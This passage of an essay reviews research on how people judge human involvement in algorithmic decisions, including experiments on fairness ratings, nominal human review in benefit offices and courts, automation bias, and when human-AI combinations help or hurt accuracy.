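Other studies find more benefit from a human who makes the decision. For *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, Nagtegaal (2021) ran two survey experiments with 109 Dutch public employees on decisions that managers make about staff. One arrangement combined an algorithm with a human who evaluated its output, according to the summary in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), which implies that the human could depart from that output. When the task was simple, employees could see the procedure as fairer with this arrangement. When it was complex, they preferred the combination to a human alone only if they saw both options together, as in the medical experiments.

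Yurrita and colleagues (2025) also ran their own experiment, which provides the strongest evidence that a human can reassure decision subjects. Its scenario, a city's search for illegal holiday rentals, was modelled on a system that Amsterdam had planned but not yet used. All 223 participants read that the city had received a report about a property. In one version, an AI system assessed the property, and its output alone determined whether the owner got a warning letter. In the other, the AI system only flagged the property, and a civil servant evaluated its output and used their own judgement to decide whether to send the letter. Participants who read the second version therefore knew that a human could change the result in every case.

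Participants rated the process with the civil servant about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. That difference is larger than the effect of failing in Wang and colleagues' experiment, although the two studies asked different questions about different decisions. Participants also rated the decision-maker as more able, more benevolent and more principled when it included a civil servant.

Ratings of benevolence, meaning goodwill towards the people affected, were still negative with a civil servant involved, averaging −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 without one. Yurrita and colleagues suggest this may be because people can switch banks but not city governments, and because a warning letter may have seemed harsh whoever sent it. The result also fits the idea that an official is a poor proxy for the person she decides about, since participants thought the civil servant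 improved the process but did not think the decision-maker was on the property owner's side.

The questionnaire may explain part of the gain in perceived fairness. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity first and the fairness of the process last. Someone who has just considered whether software has any goodwill towards property owners may judge full automation more harshly than someone asked only about fairness. Yurrita and colleagues mention their method as a possible reason they found a difference where earlier studies had not.

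The researchers also interviewed 21 holiday-rental hosts and used the interviews to choose what to test. Nearly all the hosts judged the decision-maker's integrity by the kind of model it used, and wanted to know exactly which rule they had supposedly broken. Yet in the experiment, a system that checked fixed rules scored no higher for integrity overall than one that calculated a probability. So what people ask for in an interview does not always change how they rate a procedure, and the same may be true when they ask for a human.

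### Deciding on advice or supervising

The other reason Yurrita and colleagues (2025) give for their result is the human's role. In their experiment, the human made the decision with advice from the AI, whereas in the earlier ones the human mostly supervised decisions the AI had made. If this explains the result, a claimant should feel more reassured by an official who reads the file and decides with the help of the software's score than by one who reviews refusals drafted by the software, even if both officials can change the outcome.

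The table sets out what participants in the four studies knew about the human.

| Study | The human's role | Could the human change the result? | Perceived fairness with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Staff considered each decision after the algorithm had made it | Not stated | No significant difference from the algorithm alone |
| Yurrita and colleagues (2023) | A bank employee decided when the AI had low confidence | Yes, but only in those cases | No significant difference from the AI alone |
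| Nagtegaal | A human evaluated the algorithm's output | Yes | Higher under some conditions |
| Yurrita and colleagues (2025) | A civil servant judged the AI's output and decided | Yes, in every case | Higher than with the AI alone |

The pattern fits the suggestion, but these studies differ in many other ways. Wang's participants believed they had won or lost a valuable qualification, while Yurrita's read about a stranger's loan or warning letter. The tasks, questions and participants also differed. Yurrita and colleagues also classify Nagtegaal's study inconsistently. They first describe it as one in which the human decided after receiving advice, then group it with studies that "mainly gave humans a supervisory role". If the first description is right, having a human decide after receiving advice does not always help, because Nagtegaal found a benefit only under some conditions.

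The most likely reason for the difference seems to be how clearly participants knew that a human with real power had dealt with the case. In the 2025 experiment, they knew that a civil servant had decided about the property and could have decided otherwise. Wang's participants did not know whether staff could overturn the algorithm, and those in the 2023 experiment did not know whether anyone had looked at Kim's application. The human's clear authority could therefore explain the better result, even if it makes no difference whether the human advises, supervises or decides first. Zysk and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment in which customers likewise reacted more positively when human control over an AI system was clear.

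These two explanations have different implications for the benefit office. If people care about the order of work, the office would have to let an official make each decision, with the score as advice. If they care about clear authority, the office could keep its review step, provided that an official really examines each file. It would then tell claimants that she did so and could have changed the result.

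A proper test needs both roles in the same experiment, with the human's power stated equally clearly in each. *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026) had both. In the study, 43 people renewed an identity card and applied for social housing at a self-service kiosk with simulated AI. Each person encountered one of three arrangements: AI alone, AI with human supervision, or a human advised by the AI. The human made the decision in the third arrangement, but the paper's abstract does not define what the supervisor in the second could change.

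The ratings showed no significant effects, but this is weak evidence either way. With about 14 people for each arrangement, the study would probably have missed any difference smaller than about one standard deviation. In interviews, participants valued human involvement and wanted oversight to be meaningful rather than symbolic. They also asked for a conversation before the decision to explain their circumstances, and another afterwards to appeal.

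The ratings and the interviews are compatible. People who use one kiosk for a few minutes have little evidence about whether its human supervisor is conscientious or merely symbolic. An interview prompts them to think about the difference, and they then want the supervisor to have a real role.

### What people believe about the human's power

If people react to the authority they think a human has, a statement about that authority should affect them. In Aoki's (2021) experiment on public services, which Reis and colleagues cite, an assurance that humans would still decide raised trust, though it was only a sentence in an experiment and nobody had to keep it.

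*Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that people were more likely to see automated decisions as helpful and fair if they believed that clinicians could critically assess the algorithm's output and control it. This belief mattered more than trust in the technology. But a survey cannot show that the belief causes the approval. People who trust their doctors may both approve of whatever tools their doctors use and assume that their doctors control those tools.

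Public officials also respond well to human involvement. In an experiment reported in *AI in the Public Eye*, 932 Finnish civil servants judged the legitimacy of automated assessments of what families need from child welfare services. Legitimacy means roughly that people accept the authority behind the decision as rightful. Involving a human considerably improved their ratings, and so did disclosing information about the algorithm. The paper's abstract uses only the phrase "human involvement", so it is unclear whether this human could change the assessment.

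In spring 2024, the researchers extended the experiment to a representative sample of the Finnish population, expecting citizens to be more reluctant than civil servants to delegate decisions to an algorithm. The civil servants' answers are a poor guide to how parents would feel, because parents have to imagine being subject to the decision of the human in the loop, while civil servants can easily imagine being that human and know what they would do with the file. Civil servants may also prefer a system that keeps people like them in work.

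A different question is whether people will object if human decision-makers start to use AI. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, asked 1,205 people in Germany about the choice of sites for wind turbines. Political decision-makers chose the sites either in the usual way or with support from AI. Participants thought the purely human process took citizens' views into account slightly better. Their ratings of the quality of the procedure and of its results did not detectably differ, and presenting the energy supply as a security threat did not significantly change this.

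Adding AI to a human decision reduced its legitimacy only slightly in this case, although the human decision-makers stayed in charge. In the experiments on doctors, by contrast, people thought less of a doctor who used AI. One possible reason is that people expect personal attention from a doctor but not from a planning authority. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes other evidence that the type of decision matters. In a 2018 US experiment, people judged human and algorithmic decisions similarly when the task was mechanical, such as scheduling work. The review also notes that research on how citizens see algorithmic fairness comes almost exclusively from Western democracies, so these results may not hold elsewhere.

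### An administrator who decides nothing

In the experiments so far, participants read about a human with some power or about one whose power was unclear. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, also described a human with no power. In December 2019, they surveyed 2,143 people in the UK about systems for processing permits. Each respondent chose the system they preferred from each of five pairs for work visas and five pairs for residents' parking permits.

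The researchers randomly varied six features of each system, including the human's share of the decision. In every version, an administrator processed the application, but the algorithm made 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the decision. At 100%, the administrator decided nothing, and respondents could see that her involvement was nominal. Since every version involved a human, comparing this one with the others shows how much respondents cared about the human's share of the decision.

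Half of the respondents read that the council gave out parking permits by location and had limited discretion. The other half read that it gave them out according to need and caring responsibilities and had wide discretion. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change raised or lowered the chance that respondents would choose a system.

| Change in the system | Work visas | Parking, limited discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
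|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of the decision rises from none to 25% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Human share rises from none to 50% | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Human share rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost per application rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Applicants lose the right to appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |

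For visas, people preferred a system in which the human made most of the decision to one in which the human was nominally involved, but only by 4 points. That is less than half the effect of a right to appeal and less than a quarter of the effect of raising accuracy from 80% to 99%. The human's share of the decision had even less influence on how fair respondents rated each system, with only weak evidence of an effect for visas and none for parking.

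Horvath and colleagues conclude that people wanted more human involvement in two of the three scenarios but preferred to limit it to 25% when administrators had wide discretion over parking permits. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because the 4-point rise for visas is the only effect of the human's share in the table that is significant at the 5% level. People may distrust an official who decides which carers deserve a parking space, but the results for wide discretion are also compatible with no preference either way.

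The preference for human involvement in visa decisions came mainly from people who would rather deal with an administrator in person or by phone than use an app. They chose systems with no human involvement 47% of the time and systems with 75% human involvement 54% of the time. Knowing more about AI did not significantly change people's preferences.

More human involvement also did little to make up for a system's other faults. Respondents objected to secrecy, inaccuracy and the lack of an appeal about as much when a human made most of the decision as when she made none. The clearest exception was that they minded a high cost less in the parking scenario with limited discretion. Adding an official to an inaccurate system is therefore unlikely to make people forgive its inaccuracy.

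Every system in the experiment included an administrator, so we can't tell from it whether people prefer nominal involvement to no human at all. It is also unclear what it means for an algorithm to make 75% of a decision. It could decide three applications in four, or its score could count for three quarters of the result in each. Applicants might feel very differently about these, because in the first case most of them would have no human decision-maker. Respondents also compared six features at once, and a difference in price or accuracy may have been easier to take in than a sentence about administrators and percentages.

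Respondents were also onlookers in the visa scenario, since UK residents do not usually apply for visas to work in the UK. The parking scenarios were closer to decisions they might face themselves, but the evidence that they cared about the human's share of the decision was weaker there. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review that Horvath and colleagues cite, found that people tended to prefer human involvement when a decision depends on context. Context matters much more for a disability claim than for a parking permit, so claimants may care more about the official's share of the decision than these respondents did.

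Giving an official a larger share of the decision may also change its accuracy. For visas, raising the algorithm's accuracy from 90% to 99% increased the chance that people would choose a system by about 10 points, while giving the human most of the decision increased it by 4. If acceptance rises steadily with accuracy in this range, losing about four percentage points of accuracy would cancel the gain from giving the human most of the decision. The survey gave only the algorithm's own accuracy, so respondents may have assumed that an administrator would correct its mistakes without adding any. Sele and Chugunova's participants did not manage to do this when they adjusted an algorithm's forecasts.

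## What do people want the human in the loop to do?

Whether nominal human involvement can satisfy people depends on what they want the human to do. A disability claimant may want an official involved in her case to catch the error if the software misses a medical letter. She may also want to hear bad news from a person who treats her politely. The official needs the power to change the software's score to correct the error, but not to deliver the news politely.

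### Which jobs need authority

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that lawmakers might want a human to play in an automated decision. They complain that rules often require a human without specifying what the person should do, so no one can tell whether that person is succeeding. Five of the roles cover most of what a claimant could want.

| What people may want from the human | Role in the list | Could a human without authority provide it? |
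|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Corrective | No |
| Weighing individual circumstances | Corrective | No |
| Being open to persuasion | Partly corrective, partly dignitary | No |
| Explaining the decision | Justificatory | Yes, if she can see how the software reached it |
| Answering for the result | Accountability | She can take the blame, but cannot fairly deserve it |
| Showing respect | Dignitary | Perhaps |
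| Making the process feel familiar | Interface | Yes |

Crootof and colleagues themselves give the answers for errors, explanations and blame, and the other answers follow fairly naturally from their descriptions. A claimant has less reason to care about most of the remaining four roles, which are taking over when a system breaks down, slowing the system, showing that regulators have done something about automation, and keeping people employed.

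Michigan's unemployment agency is an example of the first role. Its software, MIDAS, accused people of fraud and, if they did not reply, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases that a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a terrible error rate. But a reviewer could have helped only if she had the power to withdraw an accusation or could pass the case to someone who did.

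The same applies to individual circumstances. Crootof and colleagues describe software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows her patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can see that the estimate is wrong for him, but her knowledge helps him only if she can depart from the estimate.

An official must understand a decision to explain it, but she does not need the power to change it. She could tell the claimant that the software counted only two hospital visits, and the claimant could use that in an appeal. If she cannot see how the software produced the score, her explanation is a guess.

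People can blame an official whether or not she has any power. Crootof and colleagues use the term "liability sponge" for a human who absorbs legal and moral responsibility for a system, sometimes without being able to affect what it does. They think a human can legitimately be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A claimant who wants someone to answer for a refusal probably hopes this will make that person careful, but an official cannot be careful about a refusal she has no power to change.

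Respect is harder to classify because the argument for it has two versions. In the strong version, a human makes a decision more humane just by taking part. In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more acceptable, the human has to do something, such as consider the affected person's circumstances or let that person contest the result. A powerless official could satisfy only the strong version, and might not satisfy even that, since Folger found that people can resent having had a say that changed nothing.

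A human can provide familiarity without having any authority. A doctor can deliver a diagnosis that software made, and many patients would presumably prefer this to a message on a screen. But a familiar human can also be infuriating, like the clerk at a vehicle licensing office who can only say that the computer won't let her do anything else.

If people want a human involved because she can change the decision, nominal involvement overcomes their aversion to algorithms only while they overestimate her power. If they want respect or familiarity, it may work even if they know how little power she has, so the organisation doesn't need to mislead them.

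### Someone who might be persuaded

People may want a human reviewer because they hope to influence the decision. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) start from the finding that people generally prefer an algorithm's decision to be reviewed by a human rather than by another algorithm. They theorise that people want control over the process because it improves their chances of a favourable outcome, and that a human reviewer seems easier to influence. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review.

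This is what the theory predicts, but the evidence is indirect. People who like to be in control may prefer human reviewers for another reason, such as a dislike of any process they cannot see into.

If Lyons and colleagues are right, claimants value the official for being open to persuasion, which the benefit office may consider a fault. The office may have bought the software so that people with the same evidence get the same score, whereas an official who can be persuaded gives an advantage to people who argue well. Being heard can make a procedure seem fairer even when it changes nothing, but the theory gives claimants little reason to value nominal involvement, because persuading an official who has no influence over the outcome won't change it.

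### A hearing before an algorithm

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tests whether people see any value in a hearing when no human is listening. In the first experiment, 1,710 Americans read about John, who wanted a refund for a camera, bail before trial or a shorter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version, but the researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. When an algorithm held the hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and participants read that the algorithm could evaluate his credibility and emotions.

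Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a seven-point scale. This gap did not clearly vary with the stakes or subject matter, even though one scenario was about a smudged lens and another was about how much blame a man deserved for someone's death.

The second experiment used only the bail scenario and had 5,086 participants, enough to test whether a hearing helps one kind of judge more than the other. A hearing raised the human judge's fairness rating from 4.59 to 4.95 and the algorithm's from 4.08 to 4.30, so participants gave even the algorithm some credit for holding one. An opinion piece in The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges cannot reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument. That may be true of litigants, but these participants were rating a stranger's procedure.

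Hearings did not narrow the gap between the human and the algorithm, which was about 0.5 points when neither held one and about 0.65 when both did. This increase was not significant, and neither was a larger one in the first experiment. Combining the two results, weighted by their precision, gives an increase of about 0.17 points, which is on the edge of significance (p ≈ 0.05). People may therefore value a hearing somewhat more when a human holds it.

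Chen and colleagues (2022) suggest that an organisation could reduce the gap by offering a hearing before an algorithm where a human would have decided from written documents alone. They call this "algorithmic offsetting". The algorithm with a hearing still scored below the human without one. But when the algorithm both held a hearing and gave a decision that people could follow, its procedure seemed about as fair as that of a human who did neither. This comparison matters in practice because overworked officials often decide without a hearing and explain their decisions badly.

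### Accuracy or voice

Chen and colleagues also asked participants how accurate and thorough the judge was, whether the judge understood John's perspective, and whether John would have felt he had a good opportunity to make his case. They estimated how much of the fairness gap each belief explained. Perceived accuracy explained 29%, thoroughness 27%, understanding of John's perspective 12%, and the opportunity to make his case 2%.

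This suggests that people prefer human judges largely because they expect better decisions from them. Participants had read that both judges were highly accurate, but they apparently did not fully believe this about the algorithm. If people want a human in the loop for the same reason, she can satisfy them only if she has authority over the decision, because she cannot make it more accurate without changing it.

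The percentages are much less certain than the ratings. The researchers did not randomise these beliefs, and participants stated them after rating the procedure's fairness. Participants who had just rated the algorithm unfair may therefore have rated it less accurate too. The analysis also assumes that, after controlling for trust in legal authorities, nothing else about the participants affects both their beliefs and their fairness ratings. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify this.

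Research on consumers gives the idea some support. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that people are often willing to let an algorithm make decisions about them, especially when it offers a practical advantage. In a survey described in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, participants could keep the human or algorithm they started with or switch to the other, and they chose the algorithm 52.2% of the time. Those who chose it were evidently willing to do without a human's respect or familiarity in those situations.

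### A signature or a reason

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024), of the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, compared a human signature with a good explanation. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three official notices. One concerned an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, another a child's place in a bilingual daycare centre, and the third an application for a master's degree in psychology. Some notices carried a human signature. Others had no signature and opened with a statement that the decision was fully automated.

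The notices also differed in the reasons they gave. Some gave none, some said only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, and some stated the general rule. The most informative notices applied the rule to the case. For example, the daycare notice said either that the chosen centres had no free places or that the mother might have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

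When the notices gave no reasons, people rated the signed ones about 0.58 points fairer than the automated ones on a seven-point scale. The difference fell to 0.17 points when the notice gave the actual cause of the decision, and to 0.21 when it described what would have led to a different result. For university admission, these differences were only 0.06 and 0.08 points. For daycare, they were 0.26 and 0.36, both statistically significant. Henning and Langenbach do not establish why daycare was different. Perhaps parents' circumstances vary more, or people feel that decisions about small children need a person.

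Individual reasons raised the fairness ratings of every kind of notice, but they raised those of automated notices more (about 1.2 points) than those of signed ones (0.8 points). People rated an automated notice that explained the cause of the refusal about 0.64 points fairer than a signed notice with no explanation. The explanation also mattered more than human involvement in Guo and Chen's online diagnoses.

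The signature had the most effect on the notices that gave people the least information. This makes sense if people treat a signature as a sign that somebody looked at the case, because a specific explanation is also a sign of that. If people mainly wanted a human involved because it seemed respectful, the signature might have kept more of its effect when the explanation improved. But this is only an inference, since a specific explanation can also seem more respectful than a vague one.

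The sentence about applicable regulations contained no information, yet it raised the perceived fairness of signed notices by about 0.39 points and of automated ones by 0.30. An empty reason can therefore improve people's opinion somewhat, as an empty signature might. Neither had nearly as much effect as an explanation of the case.

### A judge who barely looks

The strongest evidence that minimal human review satisfies people comes from a later study by some of the same researchers, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments with 7,651 participants, sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final authority. Human review eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the reviewer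 gave the case minimal scrutiny.

According to *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, NJB's announcement of a talk about the research, the researchers compared a thorough review with a brief one, both for judges who had algorithmic help and for judges who worked alone. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* that people rated joint human-AI decisions much like purely human ones. AI judges scored lower on both procedural fairness and "interactional" fairness, which concerns how the decision-maker treats people.

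A thorough review by the judge did not reassure people more than a brief one, as it should have if they wanted the judge only to catch errors. This is evidence that they value a human's presence in itself. Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that this creates a risk of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a badly flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

Participants may instead have assumed that an experienced judge can spot a bad recommendation in a minute or two. They would then want the judge for her corrections but overestimate what a quick look achieves, a mistake that experience could correct. The judge also had final authority in every version with a review, so the experiments show that people care little about how much effort the judge makes, but not whether they would be satisfied with a judge who could not change anything.

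The reviewing judge closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Some groups may have better reasons than others to doubt that a judge will use her authority well.

### Control over the government

People may also want humans involved so that citizens as a whole keep control of the state. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked 1,201 people in the UK to read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail risk assessment. In one version of each text, humans did the work, and in another, AI handled routine tasks and brought practical benefits. Three more versions added a warning that the government would come to depend on AI, that nobody could properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

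The beneficial version raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. It also raised people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points, from 4.14. People can therefore believe that AI improves a service and still feel that they are losing control, so better performance alone may not remove the wish for a human. With a warning, the sense of lost control rose much further, to between 5.36 and 5.43, and trust fell below its level in the human version.

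In a pre-test with 301 people, the warning about challenges also made participants less confident that they could effectively contest unfair treatment by the state. That concern is about power, so an official who cannot change anything would do little to relieve it. But all three warnings had almost the same effect on perceived control, so participants may have been reacting to bad news about AI in general. Wuttke and colleagues measured control with statements about the country as a whole, such as whether "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect people's lives. An official's signature on a letter might make those decisions seem less anonymous without giving anyone more control over them. The study did not vary what a human reviewer could do.

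### How far hearings and reasons can replace a human

On balance, the evidence suggests that people want a human involved mostly because they believe she can change the decision, whether or not she can. The appeal of nominal involvement would then depend largely on people mistakenly believing that the human has this power. Support for this view is moderate, because it relies on people's stated beliefs and on inferences from the signature experiment, and the brief review is some evidence against it. Respect and familiarity probably also explain part of the preference, perhaps a larger part in cases like daycare.

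Henning and Langenbach's notices would suit the missing test of how people respond to a human who openly has no power. Some participants would get the signed notice with an added sentence saying that the official could not change the automated decision. Researchers would then compare ratings of this notice with ratings of the ordinary signed and automated ones.

Giving reasons can provide much of the perceived fairness that a human signature does, and an algorithm that combines a hearing with a clear decision can seem as fair as a human who offers neither. An organisation can provide these without pretending that a human made the decision. But participants in these experiments did not have their own benefits, children or liberty at stake, and they had no errors to correct. A real claimant may learn from a good explanation that the software never received her specialist's letter. She will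 then want someone who can add the letter to her file and change the score, so better reasons may increase the demand for a human with authority.

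## Does the human with the final say really decide?

A single sentence in a benefit office's rules can give officials the right to change a score. Whether they use it depends on how the office arranges their working day, and the right can fall out of use even if nobody intends it to.

### How approval becomes a habit

Imagine an official called Ruth who reviews refusals that the software has drafted. She can change any score, and the letter changes with it. When the software arrived, she had 18 files a day and enough time to read each one. Most scores looked right, so she got faster, and her manager raised the target. She now has 60 files a day and six hours to review them, which leaves six minutes per file, but reading the medical evidence properly still takes 20. If she doesn't read a file, the refusal goes out as drafted. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists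 things that undermine oversight, including productivity targets that reward quick acceptance.

More time would not help Ruth with a file that lacks a specialist's letter, because she then knows no more than the software. Sele and Chugunova's participants were in the same position, and their adjustments made forecasts slightly worse. Ruth also sees the score before the evidence. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) warn that a score can anchor people, so that they notice the evidence that fits it and overlook the rest.

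Ruth also has to think about blame. If she approves a wrong refusal, the claimant may appeal, but the software made the same mistake. If she overturns a correct refusal, the mistake is hers alone. Suppose that the second kind of mistake would cause her four times as much trouble as the first, and let p be the probability that a refusal is wrong. Overturning it is the safer choice for her only if:

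p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4

She therefore has to be more than 80% sure that the software is wrong before she overrides it. If she is only 70% sure and cares about her career, she will approve a refusal that she thinks is probably a mistake. Sterz and colleagues expect that requiring people to report every override would similarly discourage those who doubt they can justify one. They also expect accountability to make people more attentive, so an office might do better if it asked officials to explain some approvals too.

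Finally, Ruth has good reason to trust the software. If it is right about nine refusals in ten, most of her careful checks find nothing, and she learns that checking is mostly a waste of time. Psychologists call this "learned carelessness". It is hard to unlearn because Ruth rarely hears about the errors she misses, so the software seems more reliable as she reads fewer files.

### Eleven files out of sixty

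Ruth can still read some files in full if she rushes the others. Suppose that she needs two minutes to approve a refusal without reading the evidence, and another 30 minutes to overturn one, because she has to fill in a form and answer her manager's questions. Suppose also that one draft refusal in ten is wrong, and that she recognises every wrong one she reads. If she reads n files in full, her day of 360 minutes looks like this:

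20n + 2(60 − n) + 30 × 0.1n = 360

This gives n ≈ 11. On an average day, she overturns about one of the six wrong refusals and approves the other five. She has determinative authority over the 11 claims she reads but only formal authority over the other 49, although her signature looks the same on all 60.

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight, which they define mainly as oversight that reduces risk. The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Ruth has causal power because the letter changes when she changes the score. She would not have it if the office's computer discarded her corrections, and Sterz and colleagues would then call her option to correct the score a "pseudo-option".

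The second condition is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see what to do. Ruth lacks this for every file she doesn't read, and for any file with a missing letter. The third is self-control, the ability to choose an action and follow it through. She probably has it in the morning, but few people could concentrate on their sixtieth similar file. The fourth is fitting intentions. Ruth wants claimants to get what they are due, but she also wants to meet her target and avoid her manager's questions.

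Formal authority requires little more than the first condition, while determinative authority requires roughly all four. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so Ruth's oversight is weak rather than absent. They also argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, which is close to Crootof and colleagues' standard for blaming a human fairly.

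In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which a human does little more than rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. One example is border control, where an EU guard has on average 12 seconds to judge a traveller. Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation, and Ruth's job does badly on all of them.

| Wagner's criterion | Ruth's job |
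|---|---|
| Time for the task | She has six minutes for a file that takes 20 to read |
| Qualification | She knows the benefit rules but has no medical training |
| Liability if something goes wrong | She answers for refusals that she had no time to check |
| Support | She has no medical adviser to ask and no help with distressing cases |
| Who adapts to whom | She works at the pace of the software's queue |
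| Access to information | She cannot see which documents the software used |
| Agency | She may overturn any refusal, but overturns only about one in 50 |

An outsider could check most of these signs without knowing what Ruth was thinking, which makes them useful to an inspector. But Wagner gives no threshold for any of them and no rule for combining them.

### Deferring too much and overruling badly

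Governments often rely on a human reviewer to make an algorithm safe enough to use. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining the term precisely. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms well, and that most of the evidence contradicts this.

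Some of that evidence concerns automation bias, which leads people to miss problems because the system did not flag them (omission errors) or to follow bad advice despite evidence against it (commission errors). Police in London, for example, judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. According to Green, the bias can persist after training and explicit instructions to check, and explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

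Green also describes people who overrule algorithms and make things worse. Judges in several parts of the US often detain defendants despite a risk assessment's recommendation to release them before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. This may well be bad oversight, but a judge who jails someone against an algorithm's recommendation has determinative authority. Evidence that people oversee algorithms badly therefore doesn't always show that their authority is nominal.

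Green also objects that human reviewers take the blame for an institution's choices, like the "liability sponge" that Crootof and colleagues describe. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Ruth could be blamed as those investigators were, although her managers chose the software and set her target.

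*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results on how well people perform with an AI system's help. The results came from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems were mostly much weaker than today's. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Humans with AI did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

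How well a human and an AI performed together depended heavily on which was better alone. When the human was better, the combination outperformed the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team, which used the same interface and an AI that was equally accurate in both.

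| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This would fit the results in the table, but they offer it only as a hypothesis. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to what would happen in any particular office.

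The hotel review results also show that the participants did not simply defer to the AI. If they had approved everything, they would have been right 73% of the time, the same as the AI. They scored 69%, so they must have overruled it, and they were wrong more often than right when they did. More generally, when people and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the people must be using their authority. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people need to feel useful, and that approving every recommendation feels wrong to someone responsible for the result.

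Participants in these experiments usually had no manager to question their overrides and no queue of 60 files, so their behaviour is weak evidence about Ruth's. But the results mean an office with very accurate software could give Ruth more time and get worse decisions. More time is most likely to help if she can also get information the software doesn't have.

### Deciding before seeing the score

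One proposed remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers make up their own minds before they see the AI's answer. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested this online with 298 people, who imagined that they worked in a university's student support office. Using real records, participants judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. They saw predictions from a simulated AI, which was wrong about four students. About half the participants saw the prediction immediately. The rest first gave their own answer, then saw the prediction and made a final choice.

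The two-step review multiplied the odds that people accepted the AI's wrong predictions by about 1.6 (p = 0.001), whether or not the AI explained its predictions. Across all participants, final decisions were no more accurate than the AI's predictions alone (both 73%).

Earlier research had found otherwise. In one experiment, a similar procedure reduced overreliance, and in another, veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they gave their own opinion first. Spillner and colleagues suggest that their participants became more open to the AI's advice once they had spent time on a case. It is hard to know how far this applies to officials, because the participants' answers had no consequences and the researchers chose the AI's four errors at random, whereas real software tends to fail in particular kinds of cases. Still, a benefit office should not assume, without testing, that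 an extra step would protect Ruth's independence.

### Officials who caught wrong scores

Some of the best evidence that officials can use their authority well comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County in the US, hotline staff decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect, helped by a tool that shows a risk score from 1 to 20. The county discovered that the tool had shown staff some wrong scores because it had used wrong data for some families, often because a database had returned zeros in place of the real values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

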